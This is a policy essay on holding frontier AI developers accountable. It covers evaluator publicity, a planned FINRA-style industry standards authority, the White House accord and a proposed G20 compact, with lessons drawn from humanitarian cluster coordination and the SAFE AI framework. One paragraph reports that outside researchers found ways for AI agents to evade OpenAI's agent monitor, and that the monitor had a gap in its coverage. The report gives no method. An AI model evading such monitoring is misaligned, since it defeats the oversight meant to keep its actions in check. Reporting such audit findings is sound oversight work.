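Evaluators cannot give orders, so their main sanction is publicity. Companies care about their reputation with customers, investors, regulators and the researchers they want to hire. According to NPR, METR's report on the acceleration of research at Anthropic raised concern in the field, and some people called for new regulation.

A much broader public criticism followed on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Next Web noted that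 the statement came before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, when a company is especially sensitive to criticism.

The statement gives Anthropic little guidance on what to change. Its signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they would probably disagree about what a safe AI company should do. Anthropic can respond by repeating its case against pausing unilaterally and pointing out that it promised evaluators access before OpenAI did and has let METR publish unwelcome findings. That access helps outsiders judge Anthropic's conduct, but it does not answer the charge that the company is building what it warns against. Less than three weeks after the statement, it was too early to tell whether the statement had changed anything.

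Publicity can also hurt companies for being open. Critics can quote METR on Anthropic's weaknesses because Anthropic published a long report and let METR examine it. They have less to quote about a developer that discloses nothing, and other companies may learn to stay silent. Comparing companies on the same terms reduces the problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk of misalignment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models. If METR repeats the exercise, a company that withdraws will have to explain why.

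A specific finding is easier to act on than a general accusation. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that it did not cover reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. OpenAI says it now monitors every such training run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company may have planned this anyway, but outsiders now have a precise statement to check its conduct against.

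Customers could make such findings more costly to ignore. A hospital or ministry could write into its contract that a developer must fix a serious problem within, say, 90 days of an outside evaluator confirming it, or lose the next payment. By signing, the developer would accept that penalty in advance.

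## A standards body run by AI developers

A customer can use a contract to make a developer agree to a penalty in advance, but every hospital and ministry would have to negotiate its own contract. A self-regulatory body, run by an industry's members, could set the same rules and penalties for all of them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

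### How the plan lost its government supervisor

The original idea was for a body that the US government would supervise. Thomas (2026) recalls proposing one in April, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy framework it published in June, and on 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in a personal essay. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), he wanted a board of independent technical experts to review AI models. The industry would pay for the body and the federal government would oversee it. Government agencies and national laboratories would help design its tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

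This version had wide support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among supporters of a FINRA for AI. But a draft White House executive order did not get enough support within the administration, and the companies turned to a body of their own, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

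The companies have confirmed little of this. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The other two did not immediately comment. OpenAI also confirmed that the three were working on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from people who spoke anonymously to reporters, chiefly for The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed a fuller list of the planned tasks in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

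| Detail | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body modeled on FINRA | OpenAI, on the record |
| They need no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety | OpenAI, on the record |
| The body will have no government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| It should launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| It will set rules for outside testing before release, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | Press reports without named sources |
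| The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about running it | Press reports without named sources |
| It can punish a member that breaks its rules | No one |

These details date from September, and the founders may have changed them since.

In September, it was still unclear whether the authority would test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this now. If the authority took over, the developers would be paying the body that tests their models. If it left testing to the center, it would still depend on the government, though only for evidence. The second arrangement seems better because the results would be harder for the founders to influence.

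### How FINRA binds brokers

By law, a firm that wants to sell shares to the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator, and in nearly all cases must also join FINRA. This makes FINRA's rules hard to escape. FINRA drafts rules and submits them to the SEC, which can reject or amend them. FINRA's examiners inspect members' records and investigate suspected violations. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, regards the SEC's supervision as the public backstop for the arrangement.

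If an examiner finds that a broker has been paying its own bills with customers' money, the broker cannot resign from FINRA and carry on, because the law would then bar it from the business. A developer in a voluntary body could resign and keep developing AI.

| | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | The law requires it of nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Each developer decides whether to join and when to leave |
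| **Rules** | The SEC reviews them and can change them | Members have the last word |
| **Inspection** | Members must hand over records | Each member allows what it has agreed to |
| **Fines** | FINRA's rules provide for them, and the SEC can review them | Possible if members sign a contract that allows them |
| **Expulsion** | Ends the firm's business with the public | Ends the benefits of membership |
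| **Appeal** | To the SEC, then the courts | To whomever the members choose, or to a court over the contract |

A voluntary body could therefore supply two of the three things accountability requires, a standard and a fair amount of information, but it would be weak at the third, punishment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule would delay a member's new model by two months and cost it $400 million in sales, while membership is worth $100 million to it in reputation and shared tests. The member would resign. If insurers and public agencies dealt only with members, and that business were worth another $500 million, resigning would cost $600 million and the member would comply. The body's power would thus depend mostly on how outsiders treated non-members.

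FINRA's history shows that a standards body that starts with voluntary membership need not stay weak. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began that way in 1939. A 1938 act of Congress allowed the association's members to deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so firms that wanted to compete in selling new securities had good reason to join. Congress did not make membership in a self-regulatory body compulsory for nearly all brokers until 1983. But even while membership was voluntary, the association had SEC oversight and a law that let its members penalize firms that stayed out.

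Because there are so few developers, expelling a member would be harder for the AI authority than for FINRA, which oversees about 3,000 firms and can easily do without any one of them. If the three founders split the authority's costs equally, expelling one would remove a third of its budget and leave one of the most capable developers outside its rules. Everyone involved would know this before any hearing began. Members could reduce the problem by paying several years' fees in advance and forfeiting them if they left.

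### The case for starting without the government

Supporters of a FINRA-style body usually cite speed first. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. A private body can revise a test as soon as its members agree that models have outgrown it. It also doesn't have to wait for Congress, which in mid-September was considering several AI bills but had little chance of passing any by the end of the year.

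Expertise is a second advantage. Large-scale tests require costly computing power and people whom developers also want to hire, so Hassabis wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry. Developers also know which of their safeguards have failed. Lehane cited airlines as competitors that have long helped one another with safety.

Much of the support, however, was for a body supervised by government. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, makes the case most directly. It treats AI risk as a collective action problem and recommends self-regulatory organizations under federal supervision, a model financial regulators have used for nearly a century. Writing rules quickly is of limited use against such a problem without a way to make competitors follow them. The companies kept FINRA's rule-writing role but, if the reports are right, dropped its means of preventing firms from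 leaving.

Defenders of the authority could reply that the realistic alternative in 2026 was no common body at all. That is a fair argument for writing common tests and incident forms now, since these mainly require agreement on a format. A regulator could adopt them later, as the EU and California did with parts of the companies' safety policies. The argument is weaker for letting the authority decide on dangerous releases, because that is where its members' interests conflict most with its purpose.

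### Rules for rivals

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them and whose interests they protect. Gomez has his own interest in the matter because Cohere competes with the standards body's founders, but there is a real risk that companies writing the rules will use them to protect themselves.

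A rule can look neutral and still favor the developers who wrote it. Suppose the authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. This precaution would be sensible, but it would exclude every open-weight model. The founders' strongest models are all closed, so the rule would place little burden on them and could shut out some of their cheapest competitors. Whether the rule was justified would depend on how dangerous the excluded models were, and the founders should not decide that alone.

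The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar case in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety association's model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The vote had effects far beyond the association because many state and local governments routinely wrote the code into law. The Court ruled that the campaign was not immune from antitrust law. It did not need to settle whether plastic conduit was a fire hazard, as the steel makers claimed, because it objected to people with a financial interest deciding the matter by packing the meeting.

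The authority could guard against this by giving people from outside the industry a majority on its board, as FINRA does, publishing the evidence for each rule, and letting any developer join on the same terms. These measures would address the conflict of interest that arises when a lead organization competes with those it leads. They would also take control away from the founding companies, which might make them less willing to fund the authority.

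Lehane's view that the companies need no antitrust waiver is plausible for a shared test or an incident reporting form, but less convincing for a joint decision to hold back a type of product. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would not settle the matter. According to Claims Journal, it protects companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, but the article's description of the bill does not mention agreements to delay. Discounts like those that built up FINRA's predecessor would be riskier still, since three dominant suppliers that offered outsiders worse terms could be sued for an illegal boycott unless Congress allowed the arrangement.

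Critics on the right have a different complaint about self-regulatory bodies. The Washington Examiner recalls an earlier article of its own that called them opaque, unaccountable private organizations with powers that belong to the government. A federal appeals court took part of this concern seriously in 2024, when it held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. A voluntary AI body would largely avoid this objection because it would have no government power to misuse. If Congress later made membership compulsory, the objection would apply, and the body would need a public agency to oversee it for constitutional as well as practical reasons.

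### Would it replace a law?

An industry body may also weaken the case for legislation. A lawmaker reluctant to regulate can point to it and propose waiting a few years for results. Bill Gates and others have said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a public regulator that would set minimum standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The regulator could raise the standards but never lower them. If an imminent threat arose before the rules could address it, the government could intervene under an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress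 renewed it. The ban on lowering standards would prevent a retreat like Anthropic's when it dropped its pause commitment, but it could also lock in a rule that turned out to be useless.

OpenAI, at least, says it also wants a law. Lehane told reporters that the company would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through." Such support commits the company to little while Congress is unlikely to act. The founders could show that they mean it by pledging in the charter that the authority will hand its rules and records to a public regulator once one exists, and that members will not cite the authority as a reason to oppose a bill.

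### The American and British routes

The US government's main alternative so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company's main promises are strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves room for later legislation.

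The accord includes Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company as well as the three founders of the planned authority. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The accord followed two weeks later, and *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who traced it to a conversation involving Zuckerberg. Meta may prefer a promise that lets each company choose its own auditor to a body that its competitors founded. The accord and the authority could still fit together, since the accord requires auditors and the authority plans to set their qualifications. Without a common standard, one company's auditor might examine its training runs while another's only read its policies.

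The administration has also worked on a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. In August, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Secrecy may protect some tests from cheating, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a model passed a demanding review or an easy one.

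Trump's position has shifted but is not much clearer. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax", and in early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. For now, the authority cannot count on a federal regulator like the SEC.

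On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China, so the compact could reach developers that would never join an American industry body. Governments can also give orders to companies on their territory, which the authority cannot.

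But the proposed compact contains only principles, which countries can sign without changing their laws. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any wording it considered robust regulation. Britain has no dedicated AI law to offer as a model, and the magazine Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill. The compact would help the authority more if it included one concrete duty, such as requiring each government to name an agency to receive developers' incident reports. The authority could then write a common reporting form, and the agencies could punish companies that did not file it.

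### Signs that the authority binds its members

If the authority launches on schedule, its first year will provide some evidence of whether it restrains anyone. Its rules will come first, and one that hurts a founder would be a good early sign. An obvious test is whether it requires auditors to take money only from a pooled fund, which would force Anthropic to change its large contract with Accenture. Anthropic favors pooled funding in principle, so the other founders have little excuse not to propose this rule.

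If the authority refused a release, that would be stronger evidence, provided the member had a finished model, would otherwise have released it, and lost sales because of the delay. A company could easily present a delay it had already planned as obedience to the authority. To rule this out, members could file their intended release dates confidentially before each review, and the authority could publish them afterwards. Refusing a small member's model would be much weaker evidence than refusing a founder's.

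Published violations would show that the authority was looking for problems and was willing to embarrass the companies that fund it. Suppose six members each submit four models in a year, and one model in ten has a serious shortfall. The chance that all 24 are sound is about 8% (0.9²⁴), so a year without violations would suggest that the reviewers had missed something or kept it quiet. If only one model in a hundred had a shortfall, the chance would be about 79%, and a year without violations would be expected. The authority should therefore publish how many reviews it did and what each one covered, so that readers can judge how strongly a clean record suggests that the models were sound.

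An expulsion is the least likely of these signs. Even a strict body may go a year without a member that deserves expulsion, and with so few members it would probably try every other penalty first. A smaller penalty that takes effect, such as a fine that a founding member pays after losing an appeal, would be nearly as informative. But if the member resigned to avoid the fine, and its customers, insurers and cloud providers kept dealing with it as before, the other members would learn that they could leave too.

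## Who takes part and what participation costs

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their standards authority, its rules will affect many organizations that had no part in writing them. The founders could invite outsiders to comment, but a small company may have nobody to send. If it does send someone, the members may already have made up their minds. The humanitarian clusters have made much more progress with attendance than with influence over decisions.

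### How the clusters excluded local groups

In most of the countries Steets and colleagues studied, national and local charities played only a marginal part in the clusters. Some did not know about the meetings, and others could not get to the capital or had no one with time to go. Meetings were often in English or French, with no translation and a lot of jargon, and coordinators shared documents online, though not every charity could easily use the internet. These charities also had little reason to overcome the obstacles, because clusters spent much of their time on joint appeals from which the charities received little money.

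Attending did not guarantee a fair hearing. One survey respondent described meetings where organizations voted publicly on one another's funding proposals. Large, well-known organizations were approved at once, while local groups were "immediately eliminated". This is only one person's account, but it fits charities' reluctance to criticize agencies that fund them.

Clusters also weakened existing coordination. In the DRC, Uganda and the occupied Palestinian territory, aid agencies barely consulted the relevant authorities before introducing clusters. Haiti's water and sanitation cluster met at the same time as the national meetings on the subject, so nobody could attend both. The DRC's clusters improved on the sector meetings they replaced, but improved meetings can still take control away from local people if outsiders run them.

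Some existing forums were weak or dysfunctional, so clusters could not always build on them, but agencies rarely looked closely enough to know whether they could. Steets and colleagues partly blamed a "myth of speed", the assumption that an emergency leaves no time to study what is already there. In the occupied Palestinian territory, the water and sanitation cluster built on a local civil society forum and worked closely with Gaza's water authority. In Myanmar, local hubs and an officer who liaised with charities gradually brought in more local groups, some of which then partnered with international agencies. The evaluators accepted that larger meetings can be slower, but advised clusters to put inclusiveness before speed when the two conflict.

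### More members, few leaders

Fifteen years later, clusters listed many more local members. *The Humanitarian Reset* (Chaiban and Waaijman, 2025), a proposal for reforming the clusters, put the number of participating national entities at over 20,000. That figure appears to be a mistake, because Humanitarian Action counted just over 20,000 partners of every kind in 2023, including UN agencies, international charities and donors. National charities made up 45% of them, or about 9,000.

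Even 9,000 may be too high. Humanitarian Action's *The Pulse of Coordination 2024* warns that the figure may count an organization once for each cluster it belongs to. In *Local and National Actors Speak Out*, a 2025 survey of local cluster members, respondents' organizations were active in six clusters on average. At that rate, 9,000 memberships would represent only 1,500 organizations. The survey probably reached unusually active members, so the true number is likely between 1,500 and 9,000.

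Humanitarian Action's figures also show what kinds of position local charities hold.

| Local and national charities' share of | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster members | 45% | 47% |
| Members of clusters' strategic advisory groups | 24% | 27% |
| Chairs of technical working groups | 8% | 11% |
| Seats on country teams | 10% | 11% |
| Cluster lead, co-lead and co-chair positions | 5% | 7% |

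Local charities are nearly half of the members but hold few of the most powerful positions. The average country team had 32 members in 2024, so local charities' 11% share means three or four seats. All the shares rose between the two years, which suggests that more than attendance is changing, though slowly. The number of seats doesn't show whether local members changed any decisions. Handover plans are another sign of who will eventually be in charge, and only 17% of clusters had a plan in 2024 to hand over their work or close, according to Humanitarian Action.

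### Why meetings favor large organizations

Cluster meetings are only part of the meeting load. According to ReliefWeb, the average emergency operation in 2023 also had about 20 technical working groups under its clusters and eight more groups on subjects such as cash aid.

Suppose a charity belongs to six clusters that each meet twice a month. If a meeting takes four hours including travel, and each cluster requires two hours of reporting a month, the charity spends 60 hours a month on coordination. For a charity with five full-time employees, that is about 7.5% of its staff's working time. For an agency with 200 employees in the country, it is about 0.2%. The agency can also send a specialist to each meeting, while the charity may send the same person to all of them.

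The large agency also usually gets more in return. Steets and colleagues found that donors' preferences steered joint-appeal money toward large international organizations. This disappointed many charities and made them more dependent on UN agencies for funding. Staying away may therefore be sensible for a small charity, even though the cluster loses the charity's knowledge of the area.

An AI standards body with separate groups on testing, security and incident reports would create the same imbalance. A large developer has policy staff for this work, but a company with ten employees would have to send an engineer who is building its product. The body could accept short written comments, use one reporting form for all its groups and pay small organizations for their time. Merging the groups would also save time but leave fewer seats.

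### The reform of 2025

Lilly and Pearson (2026), in *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*, report that humanitarian funding fell 30% from its 2022 peak, to $33 billion in 2025. Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, responded with a reform program called the Humanitarian Reset. He asked Ted Chaiban of UNICEF and Gabriella Waaijman of Save the Children, who co-chaired an IASC policy group, to propose a simpler cluster system.

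In their June 2025 proposal, Chaiban and Waaijman described the clusters as costly, heavy, bureaucratic, centralized in capitals and "UN-centric". Evaluators had made several of these criticisms in 2010, but the cuts gave agencies a pressing reason to act. The proposal would reduce the 11 clusters and four sub-areas of protection to eight clusters.

| Before | Proposed |
|---|---|
| Shelter; camp management; the sub-area for housing, land and property | One cluster for land and shelter |
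| Logistics; emergency telecommunications | One service cluster |
| Protection; its sub-areas for child protection, gender-based violence and mine action | One protection cluster |
| Early recovery | No longer a cluster; linked to development work |
| Education; food security; health; nutrition; water and sanitation | Five separate clusters, as before |

They looked for clusters to merge that shared members, expertise, government ministries or ways of delivering aid. WFP already led both logistics and telecommunications, for example, so merging the two was fairly easy. They decided against combining health with nutrition because the two rely on different specialists and often deal with different ministries. Humanitarian Coordinators and country teams would decide which clusters each country needed.

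Chaiban and Waaijman expected lower coordination costs but did not estimate the savings, which they left to the implementation plan. The savings are probably small compared with the cuts in aid funding. If coordination still costs no more than about 1% of total aid, halving that cost would save at most about $165 million a year, while annual funding has fallen by about $14 billion. The stronger argument for merging clusters is that it could free members' time, which these figures do not include.

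The two authors also listed what could go wrong. Mergers could drive out experts and lead to expensive, poor-quality aid. A structure designed globally could be too rigid for some countries, and agencies could close clusters before anyone was ready to take over. Humanitarian Coordinators might lack the capacity for their larger role. The most telling warning is that the main obstacle so far had been carrying out existing policies, which a new structure does not make easier.

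### Local groups' part in the reform

For *Local and National Actors Speak Out* (2025), the team preparing the reform surveyed 1,046 people from local and national organizations in 41 countries over 12 days in April. Respondents ranked seven ideas for giving local groups a larger role. Requiring local leadership came first, and requiring that local organizations be included in decision-making came sixth. Respondents may have seen inclusion as another invitation to meetings that others run. In written answers, one of the most widely supported ideas was to give local groups at least half the seats on country teams and other decision-making bodies.

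The process itself gave local organizations much less power. Nobody from a local organization sat on the working group that the survey was meant to inform, or on the team that wrote and analyzed the survey. The survey team could not tell how much the answers had influenced the working group. Respondents ranked four ways to take part in the wider reform, putting representation by a network of local groups first and a survey last. All the respondents were already active in clusters, so the survey provides little evidence about groups that had never managed to join.

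The final proposal recommended that local groups help lead coordination "wherever feasible", but set no minimum share of seats for them. Eight days later, the heads of the IASC's member organizations broadly agreed to simplify the clusters. The IASC's *Bi-Annual Meeting Summary Record and Action Points* (2025) lists 22 participants, mostly from UN agencies and large international charities. Only one, Nimo Hassan of the Somalia NGO Consortium, represented an organization based in a country with clusters. The participants called strongly for "genuine inclusion" of local groups.

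NEAR, a network of local organizations, welcomed Fletcher's aims in *No more delays* (2025) but demanded action instead of pledges. In February 2026, after the IASC had announced the reduction to eight clusters, the Global Nutrition Cluster's *Local and National Actors' Consultation on Practical Actions* (2026) gave local groups an hour online, in English and French, to discuss what should happen when clusters close.

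### What agencies have carried out

The global mergers have gone ahead. According to IFRC (2026), the International Organization for Migration and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation took over the new Shelter, Land and Site Coordination Cluster on 19 February 2026. The Global Protection Cluster reports that it and its former sub-areas had formed a single team by that month, and that in March the IASC issued guidance on the change. Protection clusters in Cameroon, Colombia and Nigeria are handing over their work.

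Progress within countries was less even, at least at first. *SAG Meeting Notes* (2025), from the shelter cluster's advisory group, show that by August 2025 Somalia and Ethiopia had only started to discuss merging shelter with camp management. In Sudan, one person was already coordinating both clusters while consultations continued.

The effects of the reform are hard to separate from those of the cuts. The Global Protection Cluster (2026) reports that it lost half of its dedicated global staff after the start of 2025. It also received fewer requests for support from coordinators with a second job, who had less time for anything beyond core tasks. Across all clusters, Humanitarian Action reported that dedicated coordinator capacity was projected to fall from 69% in 2024 to 36% by the end of 2025, the lowest level since tracking began in 2018, and warned of a "hollowing out" of the system.

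Local groups may lose the most from this. In Myanmar, they joined because it was someone's job to help them take part, and an overworked coordinator is likely to drop translation and outreach sooner than a report that a donor expects. A smaller system could then depend more on the large agencies that don't need such help. Lilly and Pearson quote a warning that trust is "evaporating" in the parallel effort to limit aid to the people in greatest need.

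### AI organizations outside the main forums

Chinese developers, most small companies, and the organizations and people that use AI do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum or to the group of three planning the standards authority. Each knows something that the leading American developers may miss. For example, a hospital sees which errors a busy doctor overlooks, and a developer of open-weight models learns how people alter a model after downloading it.

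A consultation can include many groups without giving them equal influence. Drafting the EU's code of practice involved nearly 1,000 participants, but the companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the experts who led the work. These extra meetings were reasonable because the companies had knowledge the experts needed and would have to follow the code. Still, a company that can explain in private why a rule would be too expensive has an advantage over a patients' group that submits a written comment.

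Chinese developers take part in other forums. The November 2026 report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led came from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. European researchers, the British Standards Institution and organizations from Africa and the Arab world also contributed. The list includes neither DeepSeek nor any leading American developer.

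Here too, some contributors had more influence than others. Some only supplied comments, while everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese university, a Beijing AI safety institute or the conference itself. The report does not represent the position of any contributor, so being listed does not commit Tencent to anything.

The conference's priorities differ from those of the American companies, but they overlap. The report describes crime, false information and failures of critical systems as most pressing, and catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood. It still recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds before deployment where harms could be widespread and hard to reverse. The two groups could therefore work on a common test without agreeing on which risk matters most. For open-weight models, the report recommends finding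 ways to detect risks quickly, match the response to their severity and trace who is responsible. Open-weight developers could accept such rules more easily than a requirement that every model be recallable.

The report assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of controls on what deployed systems can do, and of oversight of data, supply chains and open-source software. Anyone trying to exchange warnings across borders would therefore often find no established office to receive them.

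These results apply only to the countries in the sample and do not rank them. They leave out military uses, where governments are probably least willing to cooperate. They describe countries' arrangements, so they cannot show whether Tencent tests its models more carefully than OpenAI does. Several contributors work for Chinese state-owned companies and have an interest in how their government appears. A team with different members should repeat the scoring.

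### Aid agencies write rules for their own AI

Aid agencies deploy AI themselves, and some people in the sector have tried to write common rules for it. CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in crises, developed the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI) with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The British government provided the initial funding.

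Many agencies' own policies fail because they assume that someone decides to adopt AI. CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline* describes a helpline that used a rule-based chatbot. A routine update from the supplier turned the chatbot into an AI system, and the organization had to shut the service down. A policy requiring managers to approve new AI purchases would not have caught this, because the organization hadn't bought anything new. Employees also use unapproved public AI tools to translate documents or assess needs, often because they have no approved alternative.

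*The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, points out that even an agency with a good policy cannot independently verify its own claims. The agency may not know how a supplier's system works, and its partners have no outside evidence that the system is safe. Small charities have even fewer means to check. They may end up with worse, free tools while international headquarters pay for secure ones, which would add to the existing inequality in the clusters.

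SAFE AI divides a project into four stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use, with decision points at which the organization can stop. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page sets out three levels of risk:

| Level | Use of AI | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Internal or advisory | Light oversight |
| **Enhanced** | Shapes operational decisions, with human oversight | Full assessment and assurance |
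| **High risk** | Directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information | Design together with the community, and continuous monitoring |

A charity that wants a model to help choose which families in a refugee camp receive cash would have to involve the camp's residents in the design, because this is a high-risk use. If the residents found that the model made mistakes in one of the camp's languages, the charity could stop at the next decision point. SAFE AI counts a documented refusal to use AI as a successful result, because a manager who has spent a donor's money on a pilot may otherwise feel obliged to launch it. Language is a realistic obstacle. FilmAid Kenya, which works in refugee camps, translates information into 19 languages that commercial tools support poorly.

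The framework is free, and its requirements depend on a project's risk rather than the organization's size. This is fair to the people affected, who can suffer the same harm from a small charity's mistake as from a UN agency's. But a charity with five employees must therefore meet the same requirements as WFP if both use AI to select families. More than 50 practitioners and community members took part in the consultation, a small number for a framework intended for a whole sector.

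In its accounts of SAFE AI, CDAC Network names no agency that has adopted the framework and no body that could punish an agency for ignoring it. The framework is still new, and the current version, 1.2, dates from August 2026. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guidance, tools and examples that support responsible use. Its mandatory steps therefore bind only organizations that choose to follow them. CDAC Network calls it a foundation for a system of outside checks that others still have to build.

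McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue that a shared standard would also protect agencies, because after a failure people would ask whether an agency had followed the standard rather than why it had used AI at all. This could encourage agencies to adopt the framework, but a family that wrongly lost its aid would still deserve to know why the agency had used AI, and having followed the standard should not excuse the agency from answering.

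Donors are in the best position to enforce the SAFE AI framework. They could require an agency to publish a Transparency Card, the framework's standard disclosure about a system, before spending a grant on high-risk AI. They would also need to pay for outside checks on small charities, as Sweden's aid agency does for certification under the Core Humanitarian Standard. Otherwise, the rule would favor organizations that can already afford the checks.

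Donors have less control over AI suppliers, which can change a system after an agency has approved it. A CDAC Network panel recommended contracts that keep new AI features off until the customer accepts them and let the customer take its data elsewhere. A large cloud company is unlikely to grant such terms to a single charity but might grant them to a group of agencies buying together, especially if the group let small local charities use the same contract.

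## Does the humanitarian comparison hold for AI?

Donors can make an aid agency follow rules because they pay for its work. AI developers have no donors, and they differ from aid agencies in other ways that could make the clusters a poor guide. The case for applying lessons from the clusters to AI has three premises:

1. Both fields consist of independent organizations that share some aims and have no commander.
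2. The evaluations correctly identify why coordination among aid agencies succeeded or failed.
3. The same causes operate among the organizations that build and use AI.

A comparison can be useful even when two fields differ a great deal. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Many of them warn against simply copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because private companies lead AI development and inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. Hatz argues that nuclear history can still supply concepts, show which approaches fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because these uses require less similarity between the fields.

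Even as a warning, a past failure applies to AI only if the same cause is present. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This is relevant to AI only if China would distrust an American plan for the same reason. Likewise, charities' silence about a lead agency that funds them is relevant only if money would also keep AI companies quiet.

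### Profit, rivalry and shared principles

An aid agency that leaves a district to another agency may lose a grant, but the people there still get help, which is the agency's purpose. A developer that leaves a customer to a rival gains nothing. Aid agencies also agree on principles such as impartiality, which means giving aid according to need alone. An agency can appeal to this principle when another favors a district for political reasons. AI developers have not agreed on how much risk to the public is acceptable or who should decide, so they have less common ground for criticizing one another.

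This contrast makes aid agencies look more cooperative than they are. The Humanitarian Policy Group (HPG) describes them as competing for funds, public profile and market share, and often ignoring joint frameworks that do not suit them. Ramalingam and Barnett (2010) explain in *The Humanitarian's Dilemma* that agencies want to do good but also want donors to notice, because a higher profile brings money for future work. An evaluation of the response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami found that large agencies usually go out of business because of poor financial management, and rarely if ever because of poor work in the field. Donors add to the problem by putting the quantity of aid before its quality.

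The same reasoning explains which reforms succeeded. According to Ramalingam and Barnett, voluntary codes of conduct came early because they required little of agencies. Agencies resisted reforms that required them to give up power or accept penalties. Researchers looking back in 2004 found that the binding commitments evaluators recommended after the Rwandan genocide had still not been made.

A laboratory experiment in *Competing for scarce resources during humanitarian emergencies* produced similar behavior. Participants had to weigh people's suffering against an aid organization's costs. They built up too much capacity, which sped up the response but intensified competition and made the response less effective.

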